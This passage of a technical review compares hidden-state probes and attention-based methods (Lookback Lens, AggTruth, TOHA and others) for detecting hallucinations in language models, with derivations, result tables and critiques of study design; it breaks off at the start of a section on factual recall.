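*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) tests whether more complicated probes outperform logistic regression. It covers all nine combinations of three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and three datasets (4,135 answers from TruthfulQA, 20,000 dialogue replies from HaluEval and 5,848 from FaithDial). A hallucination in TruthfulQA is a false claim about the world, while in FaithDial it is a reply that departs from a supplied source. The models read ready-made answers, some factual and some hallucinated, and the probes used the hidden state at the last token.

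Let $\mu_1$ be the average hidden state of the hallucinated answers and $\mu_0$ the average of the factual ones. The mean-difference direction is

$$\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

Suppose that both classes form bell-shaped clouds around their averages, with the same spread in every direction, described by a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Up to a constant, the log-probability of a hidden state $x$ in class $k$ is then

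$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_k) = -\tfrac{1}{2}x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x + \mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}x - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k$$

The term that is quadratic in $x$ is the same for both classes, so it cancels when we subtract one class from the other. What remains is linear:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{hallucinated} \mid x)}{P(\text{factual} \mid x)} = (\Sigma^{-1}\delta)^\top x + c$$

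This has the same form as logistic regression, with weights $w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$ and a constant $c$. Under these assumptions, no classifier can beat it, however flexible. If the spreads differed, the quadratic terms would not cancel and a linear probe would miss part of the signal. In an extreme case, some feature might be near 0 for all factual answers and near −3 or +3, in equal numbers, for hallucinated ones. The two groups would have the same average and no single threshold on the feature would separate them, but a probe that thresholds its absolute value would classify every answer correctly.

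Lee and colleagues measured how much of the signal lies along $\delta$ by restricting what logistic regression could use. These are average AUROCs over the nine combinations, each at its best layer:

| Input to the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along $\delta$ only | 0.834 |
| $\delta$ and four other directions | 0.891 |
| All directions | 0.928 |
| All directions, with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
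| All directions except $\delta$ | 0.499 |

The other directions are worth nothing without $\delta$ but raise the score when combined with it, because they can cancel noise along $\delta$. Take two features, $x_1 = s + n$ and $x_2 = n$, where $s$ is +1 for hallucinated answers and −1 for factual ones, and $n$ is noise. The class averages differ only in $x_1$, so $\delta$ points along it, and a probe restricted to $\delta$ cannot remove the noise. Although $x_2$ is useless on its own, a probe with both features can compute $x_1 - x_2 = s$ and get every answer right. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ in the formula above cancels noise in this way, but it is hard to estimate in about 4,000 dimensions. A method that estimates $\Sigma$ conservatively reached 0.920, which closes 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952.

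Lee and colleagues present the fall to chance as proof that the mean difference is necessary. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because logistic regression has to fail once the class averages are equal. Start with all its weights at zero and its constant set so that every answer gets the same probability $\pi$, the share of hallucinated answers in the training data. With $y_i = 1$ for a hallucinated answer and 0 otherwise, the slope of the training loss is proportional to

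$$\sum_i (\pi - y_i)\,x_i = N_1(\bar{x} - \mu_1)$$

where $N_1$ is the number of hallucinated answers and $\bar{x}$ is the average of all hidden states. Removing $\delta$ makes $\mu_1$, $\mu_0$ and $\bar{x}$ equal, so the slope is zero. The loss has no other valleys, so training leaves the weights at zero and every answer gets the same score. That would happen even in the example with values near 0 and ±3, where the classes remain perfectly separable.

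A better test is whether a nonlinear probe outperforms a linear one when both use the full hidden state. Lee and colleagues trained a neural network with 256 hidden units on the same layers, and its AUROC was within 0.002 of logistic regression's in all nine combinations. They also compared how much each class varies along its 20 main directions, and the two lists correlated at 0.96 or higher. This is weaker evidence, since any two lists sorted from largest to smallest tend to correlate.

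L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights by adding a multiple of $\lVert w \rVert^2$ to the training loss, may matter more than the architecture. On the instruction-tuned versions of the three models, strengthening it raised logistic regression's score from 0.935 to 0.957. In the main comparison, the 256-unit network matched logistic regression at 0.952, so nonlinearity itself can't explain SAPLMA's lower score of 0.919.

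The study also includes twelve more elaborate alternatives, such as probes that use the change between adjacent layers or translate the hidden state into scores for words in the vocabulary. The eleven that can be scored on the dataset they were trained on had AUROCs from 0.680 to 0.890, all below logistic regression. But Lee and colleagues designed most of them to test particular hypotheses, so the result is weak evidence about how the best published methods would do. They also cite an exception, *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025), in which Liang and Wang found that neural networks beat linear probes at flagging individual tokens in freely generated text.

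To test whether the model uses $\delta$, they shifted Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states along it at layer 18 while the model took a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Accuracy moved in the expected direction, with a difference of 5.8 percentage points between the two ends of the range they tried. Shifts along ten random directions gave results within about 2 points of one another. This is some evidence that the model uses $\delta$, though it comes from one model and one dataset.

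The directions from different datasets had little in common. The cosine between two of them,

$$\frac{|\delta_A \cdot \delta_B|}{\lVert\delta_A\rVert\,\lVert\delta_B\rVert}$$

is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It averaged about 0.12, an angle of roughly 83 degrees, although that is still well above the 0.013 expected of random directions. When they split TruthfulQA by question category, the directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.85. They conclude that different kinds of hallucination have different directions. However, the two halves of TruthfulQA also share their format and the way their wrong answers were written, so a probe that had learned those features would show the same pattern.

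### One layer or several

Probes usually do best on a model's middle layers. In Lee and colleagues' study, logistic regression scored 0.910 a quarter of the way up the model, 0.941 halfway, 0.934 at three quarters and 0.918 at the last layer. The best layer ranged from the 12th to the 14th for Llama and from the 14th to the 16th for Mistral, and was always the 18th for Qwen. Zhou and colleagues also found their best probes in middle layers and call this poorly understood. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* reports the same pattern for quantized models.

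The signal can appear much earlier. CH-Wang and colleagues' probes reached 95% of their peak performance as early as layer 4, then improved slowly until somewhere between layers 10 and 20. Their prompts included the source text, which may be why so few layers were enough.

Combining layers improves little on the best single layer. Lee and colleagues train a separate logistic regression on every layer, pick the best five by cross-validation on the training data, and average their predictions. This method, LayerMix, scored 0.954, compared with 0.944 for averaging over all layers and 0.952 for the best single layer. They chose that single layer by its test scores, which nobody can do in practice, so LayerMix is mainly a safe way to avoid a bad layer.

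Cross-layer attention probing, Suresh and colleagues' method of running a small transformer over the hidden states of all layers, scored 0.928 on the same data. The comparison is slightly unfair because Lee and colleagues trained it on two thirds of the examples at a time and their own method on four fifths, and because Suresh and colleagues designed it for answers that the model generates. Still, these results don't suggest that learning how to weight the layers is better than averaging a few good ones.

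Larger models are easier to probe. Across 25 models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, scores on TruthfulQA at the best layer rose from 0.865 for the smallest Qwen2 to 0.979 for Llama-3.1-70B. There are exceptions to this increase, although Lee and colleagues call it monotonic. On HaluEval, the score was 0.965 for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B and 0.970 for the 8B version.

### Answers the model reads and answers it writes

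The scores of 0.95 come from ready-made answers, whereas a model generates its confabulations itself. If the scores held for generated answers too, attention weights could add very little. Lee and colleagues tested this in a small pilot with 817 answers that the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B had generated to TruthfulQA questions, 370 of them hallucinated. The direction $\delta$ from ready-made answers separated the hallucinated answers from the rest with an AUROC of 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. It was also nearly perpendicular to the mean-difference direction of the generated answers, with a cosine of −0.095.

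CH-Wang and colleagues had seen something similar with news summaries. They used both hallucinations that Llama-2-13B produced and summaries that people had edited to contain errors. Probes trained and tested on edited errors had an F1 of 0.86. Probes trained on the model's own errors scored 0.75 on other errors the model made, but only 0.17 on edited ones. The gap was much smaller in the other two tasks, and the researchers suspect that differences in annotation made the news result worse.

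Probes trained on a model's own answers score lower than probes trained on ready-made ones. On TruthfulQA, Lee and colleagues report 0.943 for Qwen2.5-7B reading ready-made answers, while Zhou and colleagues report 0.794 for their best probe on answers that Qwen2.5-7B wrote. The gap of 0.15 is large, though the two studies differ in other ways, including how they label answers. Some of the model's own errors may also be intrinsically harder to detect. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe a class of hallucinations whose hidden states largely overlap with those of correct answers.

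### Choosing tokens in the answer

A probe on exact answer tokens, as Orgad and colleagues propose, first needs some way of finding them. In a long response that usually means a separate extraction step. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by using the model's uncertainty to choose tokens. At each step of generation, a model gives every possible next token a score called a logit. They take the $K$ highest logits, $a_1, \dots, a_K$, treat them as amounts of evidence, and define

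$$\mathrm{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k + 1)}$$

where EU stands for epistemic uncertainty. It is low when the top logits are high. In their example about the US president, Qwen2.5-7B's five listed logits for the first word of the answer add up to 107.15 without any context, so EU is 5/112.15, or 0.045. With the false claim about "Oliver Trump" in the prompt, they add up to 144.65 and EU drops to 0.033. The model is wrong in the second case, yet its uncertainty is lower, so EU is a poor error detector by itself when the context is misleading. Zhou and colleagues use it only to decide which hidden states the probe should read.

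They tested this on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and a set of mathematics questions, with three models: Fanar1-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-12B. The label was whether the answer was correct, which is the broad sense of confabulation. Averaging their nine results for each method gives:

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the answer, no probe | 0.685 |
| Probe on the single most or least uncertain token | 0.724 |
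| Probe on the exact answer tokens | 0.754 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.768 |
| Probe on an average over selected tokens | 0.768 |

The averaging probe ties with a plain probe on the last token, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as the best overall. Each came first among the probes in four of the nine cases, and a probe on the exact answer tokens came first in the other. They also recommend high-uncertainty tokens in their conclusion, but in their layer-by-layer results on TriviaQA, the best choice was an average over the five least uncertain tokens and the last one. Reading several tokens seems to help sometimes, but uncertainty does not seem to reliably indicate which ones to read.

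Probing the exact answer tokens worked no better than probing the last token here, which doesn't fit well with Orgad and colleagues' result. One possible reason is that attention can copy information from the answer to later tokens, so the last token of a short response may already contain most of the information a probe uses.

This is less likely to work in a text of several paragraphs that mixes true and false claims. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes a pilot in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote long responses to 200 prompts, which a model then split into separate claims. Neither the probability of a claim's tokens nor the entropy of Llama's predictions predicted whether the claim was correct any better than guessing.

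Hidden-state probes can detect factual errors in long-form text, including text from large models. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (2025), Han, Band and colleagues tested detectors on open models with up to 405 billion parameters. A lightweight probe on the hidden states of a single generated text performed about as well as methods that compare many samples.

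### Predicting errors before the answer exists

A probe can also predict from the prompt alone whether the model is about to make a mistake, so a system could look up the answer or decline the question before generating anything. *FactCheckmate* (2024) trains such a classifier on the hidden states of the question. As a control, it trains the same classifier on Llama-2-7B's word embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and accuracy stays close to 50%. The paper concludes that question difficulty plays no part in the result. The control rules out a probe that merely recognizes difficult words, but difficulty can also depend on how ordinary words combine, and the model has not yet combined them when they enter the first layer.

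Miftakhova and Zaytsev's *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* changes both the labels and the way the probe combines tokens. The usual label comes from one answer, the model's most probable one. If a model answers a question correctly six times in ten, that label may be "right" even though the risk of an error is 40%. Miftakhova and Zaytsev instead sample $N = 10$ answers and use the share of wrong ones as a soft target:

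$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} Z_j$$

where $Z_j$ is 1 if answer $j$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. The average of $\hat{y}$ over repeated sampling equals the true error rate $p$, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. For $p = 0.5$, that is 0.16 with ten samples and 0.5 with one.

The experiments tested five models with up to 9 billion parameters on SQuAD, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Each prompt included a paragraph that the model was supposed to use, so the questions were not closed-book. An answer counted as wrong if it did not match the reference answer, whatever the cause of the error.

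The baseline is a linear probe on the unweighted average of all prompt tokens' hidden states. The alternative is an attention-pooling probe, which learns a query vector and uses it to weight the tokens. When both probes were trained on the same right-or-wrong labels, attention pooling did better in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 0.086 AUROC. Training on soft targets added another 0.027 on average. The gains vary a lot. Attention pooling raised the AUROC from 0.586 to 0.770 for Qwen2.5-7B on SQuAD, but lowered it from 0.569 to 0.544 for Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA.

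The paper says the largest gain from pooling is 23.1 points, but the largest in its results tables is 22.4, on yes/no questions from the BoolQ dataset. On the three main datasets, the largest gain is 18.3 points, or 21.5 if the pooling probe is also trained with soft targets. Pooling sometimes fails altogether. On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, it scored exactly 0.5 with Qwen2.5-3B, while the linear probe scored 0.639.

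Probes can be less accurate when they predict errors before the model generates an answer. With soft targets, the pooling probe for Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.857 on SQuAD before generation and 0.875 after it. On HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, the same kind of probe for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.588 before and 0.727 after.

The gain from pooling is not evidence for reading a model's attention patterns, because the probe learns its own weights $\alpha_j$ and never receives the heads' weights $a_{ij}$. The size of the gain also depends on how poorly a plain average performs on a long prompt. Suppose the hidden states of 3 tokens out of 150 shift in some direction when the model is about to make an error, and every token has independent noise in that direction. Averaging all 150 divides the shift by 50 but the noise only by $\sqrt{150}$, about 12. A probe that puts equal weight on the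 3 relevant tokens keeps the whole shift and still divides the noise by $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.7. Its signal-to-noise ratio is about seven times higher, using the same hidden states.

The last token of the prompt, which Kazei's probe uses, would be a stronger baseline because its hidden state can contain information from the whole question. The linear probes also use the last layer, which is often not the best one, so a better layer might have narrowed the gap further. To test the model's own attention, a researcher could keep the classifier and hidden states fixed and replace the learned weights $\alpha_j$ with weights $a_{ij}$ from the model's heads.

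## Attention to a supplied text

Attention weights are most likely to help detect confabulation when the prompt contains the evidence for the answer. To summarize a news article, a model has to move facts from the article into the summary, and the attention heads that do this put weight on the article's tokens. If these heads attend instead to the words the model has just written, the model may be adding details that the article lacks. Chuang and colleagues built Lookback Lens on this hypothesis. It detects contextual hallucinations, so its results don't show whether attention also reveals false answers to closed-book questions.

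### The lookback ratio

Suppose the prompt has $N$ tokens and the model has generated $n$ tokens so far. As the model produces the next token, a head puts weight $a_j$ on each earlier token $j$. The lookback ratio compares the head's average weight on the two parts of the text:

$$A_{\text{context}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j, \qquad A_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=N+1}^{N+n} a_j, \qquad \mathrm{LR} = \frac{A_{\text{context}}}{A_{\text{context}} + A_{\text{new}}}$$

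If a head puts 80% of its attention on a 500-token prompt and 20% on the 20 tokens generated so far, the average weight per token is 0.80/500 = 0.0016 for the prompt and 0.20/20 = 0.01 for the generated tokens. The ratio is then 0.0016/(0.0016 + 0.01), or about 0.14. If the head splits its attention evenly between the two, the averages become 0.001 and 0.025, and the ratio drops to about 0.04.

A head that spreads its weight evenly over every token has a ratio of 0.5 at any length. But if the first head keeps its 80/20 split until the model has generated 100 tokens, its ratio rises from 0.14 to 0.44. The ratio therefore depends on how many tokens the model has generated as well as on how the head divides its attention.

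Lookback Lens feeds the ratios of all 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7B-Chat, averaged over a span, to a logistic regression that estimates how likely the span is to be factual. A positive weight means that more attention to the prompt on that head raises the estimate. Many weights are negative, so on those heads more attention to the model's own words raises it. Chuang and colleagues suggest that these heads keep the text consistent with itself. When they trained on question answering and tested on summaries, the 100 heads with the most positive weights scored an AUROC of 0.754, the 100 with the most negative weights 0.744, and the 100 with the largest weights of either sign 0.828. All 1,024 heads together scored 0.853. Because heads with negative weights also help, the original hypothesis that more attention to the prompt indicates factual text is too simple, although the weights of individual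 heads are hard to interpret if their ratios rise and fall together.

### The first comparison with hidden states

Llama-2-7B-Chat summarized 1,000 news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset and answered 2,655 questions from Natural Questions. Each question came with three documents, and only the middle one contained the answer. GPT-4o labeled 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers as free of hallucinations, and marked the hallucinated phrases in the rest. In small checks, people agreed with its labels on 97% of summaries and 94% of answers.

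Chuang and colleagues used the model's own responses because they expected its attention to be more meaningful on text it had written itself. They also worried that a classifier trained on ready-made hallucinations would learn to tell who wrote a text.

They compared lookback ratios with hidden states in two settings. In the first, the classifier gets spans that are entirely hallucinated or entirely factual. In the second, it gets every window of eight consecutive tokens, and a window counts as hallucinated if it overlaps a hallucinated phrase. The second setting is closer to real use, since nobody has marked the spans in advance. These are the AUROCs on held-out data:

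| Input | Trained on | Spans, same task | Spans, other task | Windows, same task | Windows, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, layer 24 | Questions | 0.920 | 0.813 | 0.974 | 0.583 |
| Hidden state, layer 28 | Questions | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.973 | 0.577 |
| Hidden state, layer 32 | Questions | 0.896 | 0.794 | 0.971 | 0.561 |
| Lookback ratios | Questions | 0.912 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.661 |
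| Hidden state, layer 24 | Summaries | 0.831 | 0.830 | 0.974 | 0.583 |
| Hidden state, layer 28 | Summaries | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.952 | 0.588 |
| Hidden state, layer 32 | Summaries | 0.825 | 0.818 | 0.948 | 0.594 |
| Lookback ratios | Summaries | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.853 | 0.660 |

The window scores for layer 24 are identical in both directions, which is probably a copying error.

Neither input is consistently better for classifying spans. Hidden states lead slightly on questions, and lookback ratios lead by 0.055 on summaries. Lookback ratios transfer better from questions to summaries, and hidden states transfer better from summaries to questions. Each score comes from a single run, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little. Hallucinated and factual spans probably also differ in length and position, because a hallucinated span is a marked phrase while a factual span can be a whole response.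 Position affects the lookback ratio.

On windows, hidden-state probes score about 0.10 higher than attention-based probes on the task they were trained on and about 0.07 lower on the other. Neighbouring windows share seven of their eight tokens, and all windows from one response share its topic. If the training and test halves contained windows from the same responses, a probe with 4,096 inputs could score well by recognizing near-copies. That would explain why hidden-state probes score 0.97 on one task and only 0.58 on the other. But the attention-based probes' 0.66 on the other task is also poor, and a detector this weak would raise many false alarms.

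### How strong the baseline was

Chuang and colleagues chose layers 24, 28 and 32 based on Azaria and Mitchell's work on true and false statements. These are all in the last third of the model, whereas Lee and colleagues' best layers for two other 32-layer models were between the 12th and the 16th. Lookback Lens also did best with attention heads from the middle of the model. When trained on question answering and tested on summaries, it scored 0.812 using only layers 13 to 16, compared with 0.664 using only layers 29 to 32.

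Further tests make it less likely that the choice of layer explains the whole gap on windows. Chuang and colleagues tried layer 20, four layers joined into one input of 16,384 numbers, and the average or maximum over all 32 layers. These scored between 0.567 and 0.595 when tested on the other task. Replacing hidden states with the outputs of attention blocks gave at most 0.607. But they tested no single layer below the 20th, and averaging over 32 layers can blur a signal that is strong in only a few.

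The hidden-state classifiers fitted their training spans perfectly and also used the software's default penalty on large weights. A stronger penalty might have helped them, as it did in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Most importantly, Chuang and colleagues did not train a classifier on both inputs together. Their results show that a classifier using 1,024 lookback ratios can compete with one using a late hidden state from one model, but not that combining the two inputs improves detection.

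A hidden-state probe can outperform Lookback Lens when its layer is better chosen. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) used validation data to choose the layer and applied logistic regression to the hidden state at the final full stop. Their probe had F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.99 on two sets of news summaries, 5 to 8 points above Lookback Lens. On stories whose last sentence contradicts an earlier fact, for example when a bald character goes for a haircut, the probe scored 0.75 and Lookback Lens 0.48.

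However, this test put attention-based probes at a disadvantage, because GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini wrote the errors and a separate Gemma-2 model processed them. Gemma-2's attention over a finished sentence cannot show the lapse of attention that may have led another model to write it. The hidden-state probe can still work if Gemma-2's hidden states represent the contradiction. O'Neill and colleagues also acknowledge that errors written on request may contain artefacts that make them easier to detect.

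### A larger model, and choosing better text

Lookback ratios have the same meaning in every model, so a classifier trained on one model might work on another. Llama-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 attention heads and Llama-2-13B-Chat has 1,600, so the 7B classifier can't use the 13B model's ratios directly. Chuang and colleagues ran both models on the same text and fitted a linear regression that predicts the 7B model's ratios from the 13B model's. They could then apply the 7B classifier to the 13B model without retraining the classifier.

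| Training and test data (spans) | Trained on 13B | Trained on 7B, used on 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, then summaries | 0.840 | 0.735 |
| Summaries, then questions | 0.843 | 0.782 |
| Questions, then other questions | 0.933 | 0.806 |

The classifier loses between 0.06 and 0.13 but stays well above chance. The 13B model read text that the 7B model had written, so this doesn't test how well the classifier finds the larger model's own errors. The mapping between heads also needs data from both models. Bar-Shalom and colleagues later tried to remove this requirement with a detector for models it wasn't trained on.

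Chuang and colleagues also used Lookback Lens to reduce hallucinations during generation. The attention weights at a given step are the same whichever token the model picks next, so the classifier cannot choose between single tokens. The method instead samples eight continuations of eight tokens each, keeps the one the classifier scores highest, and repeats.

Choosing continuations with Lookback Lens, an attention-based classifier, raised the share of correct summaries from 49.0% to 58.6% on 1,000 articles from XSum, a dataset of one-sentence summaries. Choosing them with a hidden-state classifier gave 47.5% to 48.9%, so sampling several candidates did not produce the gain by itself. A text classifier trained on about 731,000 examples reached 59.0%. On Natural Questions, Lookback Lens scored 74.2%, compared with up to 73.9% for hidden states and 71.2% for ordinary generation. The classifier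 trained on the 7B model also improved the 13B model's XSum results, but only by 3.2 points.

### Counting only the passage

The prompt in Lookback Lens includes the instructions and the question as well as the source text, so its ratios can change when somebody rewrites the instructions. Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *AggTruth*, count only attention to the source passage. Their simplest feature for each head is the total weight on the passage's $C$ tokens:

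$$\mathrm{Sum} = \sum_{i=1}^{C} a_i$$

If the whole prompt in the earlier example were the passage, this value would be 0.80 however many tokens the model had generated. But for a head that spreads its weight evenly, the value would fall from 500/520, or 0.96, at the 20th token to 500/600, or 0.83, at the 100th. Matys and colleagues therefore add the passage's share of the total length as a separate feature, so that the classifier can correct for this decline.

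They also tried three features that describe how a head distributes its attention:

- the entropy of the weights, which is low when a head concentrates on a few tokens;
- the average cosine similarity between a head's weights and those of the other heads in its layer;
- the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure of difference between probability distributions, between a head's weights and the layer's average.

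For the entropy and the distance, AggTruth adds the attention weight outside the passage as one extra entry so that the weights still sum to one. The weights that produce a word come from the position before it, so AggTruth instead describes each word by the weights from the next step, when the word itself attends to the text.

The experiments used windows of eight tokens, GPT-4o labels and four models. A human expert's labels for 75 samples agreed with GPT-4o's at a kappa of 0.7. Unlike Chuang and colleagues, they also tested each classifier on a new dataset for the same task. For classifiers trained on Natural Questions this was HotpotQA, and for those trained on CNN/DailyMail it was XSum. The results for Llama-2-7B, with the two datasets of the new task averaged, were:

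| Input | Trained on | Same dataset | New dataset, same task | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, layer 24 | Questions | 0.945 | 0.717 | 0.627 |
| Lookback ratios | Questions | 0.833 | 0.752 | 0.662 |
| AggTruth Sum | Questions | 0.799 | 0.723 | 0.690 |
| Hidden state, layer 24 | Summaries | 0.982 | 0.700 | 0.668 |
| Lookback ratios | Summaries | 0.882 | 0.700 | 0.522 |
| AggTruth Sum | Summaries | 0.885 | 0.706 | 0.692 |

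The hidden-state probe's large lead disappears when the dataset changes, even if the task stays the same, so much of its score of 0.945 or 0.982 must come from something specific to the dataset. Probes that use lookback ratios can also fail to transfer. When Matys and colleagues trained them on summaries and tested them on questions, they scored close to chance, although Chuang and colleagues had reported 0.660. Matys and colleagues used a different prompt and partly different data, so the original advantage seems to depend on details of the set-up.

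Across all four models, AggTruth beats the best of three hidden-state layers in 13 of 16 tests on a new task. Some gaps are large. Trained on summaries and tested on HotpotQA, AggTruth scores 0.749 for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.604 for the best hidden-state layer. On the same test for Llama-3.1-8B, hidden states score higher, with 0.860 compared with 0.766 for AggTruth.

These comparisons are biased towards AggTruth, because Matys and colleagues report the combination of feature and head selection that did best on the test sets. The choice of heads has a large effect. On Llama-2-7B, training on questions and testing on XSum gives 0.582 with all heads and 0.670 with the selected 48%. The hidden-state probes were limited to the last layer or the layer four or eight below it, and a limited choice of layers was also the main weakness of the Lookback Lens baseline. Again, no classifier uses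 both attention and hidden states.

### Distance from the prompt

A total or a ratio ignores which generated tokens depend on which. Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, use these connections in a detector called TOHA. For each head, TOHA treats every token as a node in a graph and sets the distance between two tokens to one minus the attention weight between them. Strong attention therefore puts tokens close together. TOHA then sets all distances within the prompt to zero and finds the cheapest set of edges that connects every response token to the prompt, directly or through other response tokens. This set of edges is a minimum spanning forest $F$. The head's score is its total length divided by the number of response tokens $|R|$:

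$$d = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{(i,j) \in F} (1 - a_{ij})$$

For example, a response might have two tokens. The first puts a weight of 0.7 on some prompt token, so its distance from the prompt is 0.3. The second puts a weight of 0.6 on the first response token, and its largest weight on any prompt token is 0.2, so its distance is 0.4 from the first token and 0.8 from the prompt. The shortest forest connects the first token to the prompt and the second token to the first. Its length is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, which gives a score of 0.35.

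Now suppose the first token's highest attention to any prompt token is 0.1. Its distance to the prompt rises to 0.9, and the shortest connection runs through the second token, with a total length of 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 and a score of 0.6. A response that is weakly connected to the prompt gets a high score, which TOHA treats as a sign of hallucination.

TOHA chooses its heads with about 100 labelled responses:

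1. Compute $d$ for every head and response.
2. Rank the heads by how much higher their average $d$ is on hallucinated responses than on grounded ones.
3. Average the scores of the top $N$ heads, for each $N$ from 1 to 10, and keep the $N$ with the highest AUROC on the labelled responses.

The final detector is this average, with no trained weights. The same four heads in Mistral-7B and the same three in Llama-2-7B stood out on three datasets.

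Bazarova and colleagues also compared TOHA with a linear probe trained on 100 examples from Llama-2-13B:

| Dataset | Linear probe | TOHA |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (long answers) | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| CNN/DailyMail and recent news (summaries) | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| CoQA (conversational questions) | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| XSum (one-sentence summaries) | 0.58 | 0.66 |

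TOHA's advantage is very large on CoQA and negligible on CNN/DailyMail, where both detectors are close to chance. A linear probe must learn thousands of weights from 100 examples, while TOHA only selects up to ten heads. The result is therefore good evidence that the attention signal is easy to learn, but weak evidence that hidden states lack it, since the probe could outperform TOHA with several thousand labels.

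The graph seems to add something beyond simpler attention features. When Bazarova and colleagues applied the same head selection to a lookback-style ratio, it scored 0.76 on CoQA and 0.59 on XSum for Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.90 and 0.68 for TOHA. This test doesn't cover the full Lookback Lens, which learns weights for all heads. TOHA also needs to ignore distances within the prompt, since including them lowered its CoQA score from about 0.90 to 0.75 for one model and 0.60 for another.

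Many of the heads that TOHA selects are copying heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token pattern and copy what came next. The heads it selected repeatedly were frequently among the model's 25 strongest copying heads. Researchers can identify copying heads without labelled hallucinations, which suggests a version of TOHA that needs no such labels. Averaging the four strongest copying heads gave 0.89 on CoQA and 0.62 on MS MARCO for Llama-2-7B, nearly as good as the full method. For Mistral-7B it gave 0.77 and 0.66, well below the full method's 0.89 and 0.76.

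When a copying head has nothing to copy, it often attends to the first token instead, and Bazarova and colleagues saw this pattern more in hallucinated responses. The first token is a common attention sink. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) also links lookback ratios to sinks, because a head's attention weights must add up to one.

### When attention finds the right passage

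Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) also examined copying heads in *ReDeEP*, a study of how Llama-2-7B-Chat uses retrieved documents. They replaced the attention scores of the 32 strongest copying heads with random numbers and did the same to other heads in the same layers. Disrupting the copying heads made the model much worse at predicting truthful responses, so these heads affect accuracy rather than just correlating with it.

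A model can attend to the right evidence and still contradict it. Sun and colleagues took hallucinated responses, found the part of the source that received the most attention during each error, and asked GPT-4o whether it was relevant to the conflict. It was relevant in 77.5% of cases. They conclude that the model usually loses the information after a head retrieves it. Attention weights record which tokens a head attended to, but the loss happens later, so a hidden state from a later layer is a better place to look for it. The 77.5% figure depends on GPT-4o's judgement, and it doesn't rule out that the amount of attention also drops during errors.

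A second problem is that the source can support a claim even when attention to the source is low. Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, point out that evidence can reach a word indirectly. If a model first states that a company earned $10 million and spent $7 million, it can work out a profit of $3 million by attending to its own sentence. With the lookback ratio, this would count against the answer on heads with positive weights. TOHA is less vulnerable because its forest can connect the profit to the source through the earlier figures.

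Hidden states may also reveal directly how much a model relies on the source. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, looked at the 5% of directions in the hidden state that have the least effect on the scores of possible next words. If $P$ projects a hidden state $x$ onto these directions, their measure is

$$\mathrm{DMR} = \frac{\lVert P x \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

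the fraction of the vector's length that lies in them. To test whether these directions matter for using a source, they shuffled this part of the hidden state between tokens in four layers of Qwen3-8B. Some prompts contained a passage that contradicts common knowledge, and the share of cases in which the model preferred the passage's answer fell from 0.88 to 0.22. On questions about cities that the model answered from memory, accuracy only fell from 1.00 to 0.99. The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where the preference for the passage fell from 0.83 to 0.65.

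Kuleshova and colleagues' detector, DarkLens, combines this measure with an estimate of how strongly the model draws on its memory, also computed from hidden states. It outperformed ReDeEP, which uses attention, by 5 to 8 AUROC points on MS MARCO. They did not compare it with Lookback Lens or TOHA. Still, the result suggests that hidden states can show how much a model uses its source, which lookback ratios were designed to measure.

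## Attention to the question when the answer comes from memory

When a model answers a closed-book question, it has no source text to attend to, so low attention to a source cannot signal an error. Attention could still reveal errors if the model uses it to retrieve facts from memory, because a failed retrieval might produce unusual attention weights.

### How a model retrieves a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced factual recall in two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". Their main tool was attention knockout, which sets chosen attention scores to minus infinity so that the softmax gives those tokens zero weight. If the probability of the right answer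 then falls, the model needed information carried by the blocked attention.

Their results suggest three steps:

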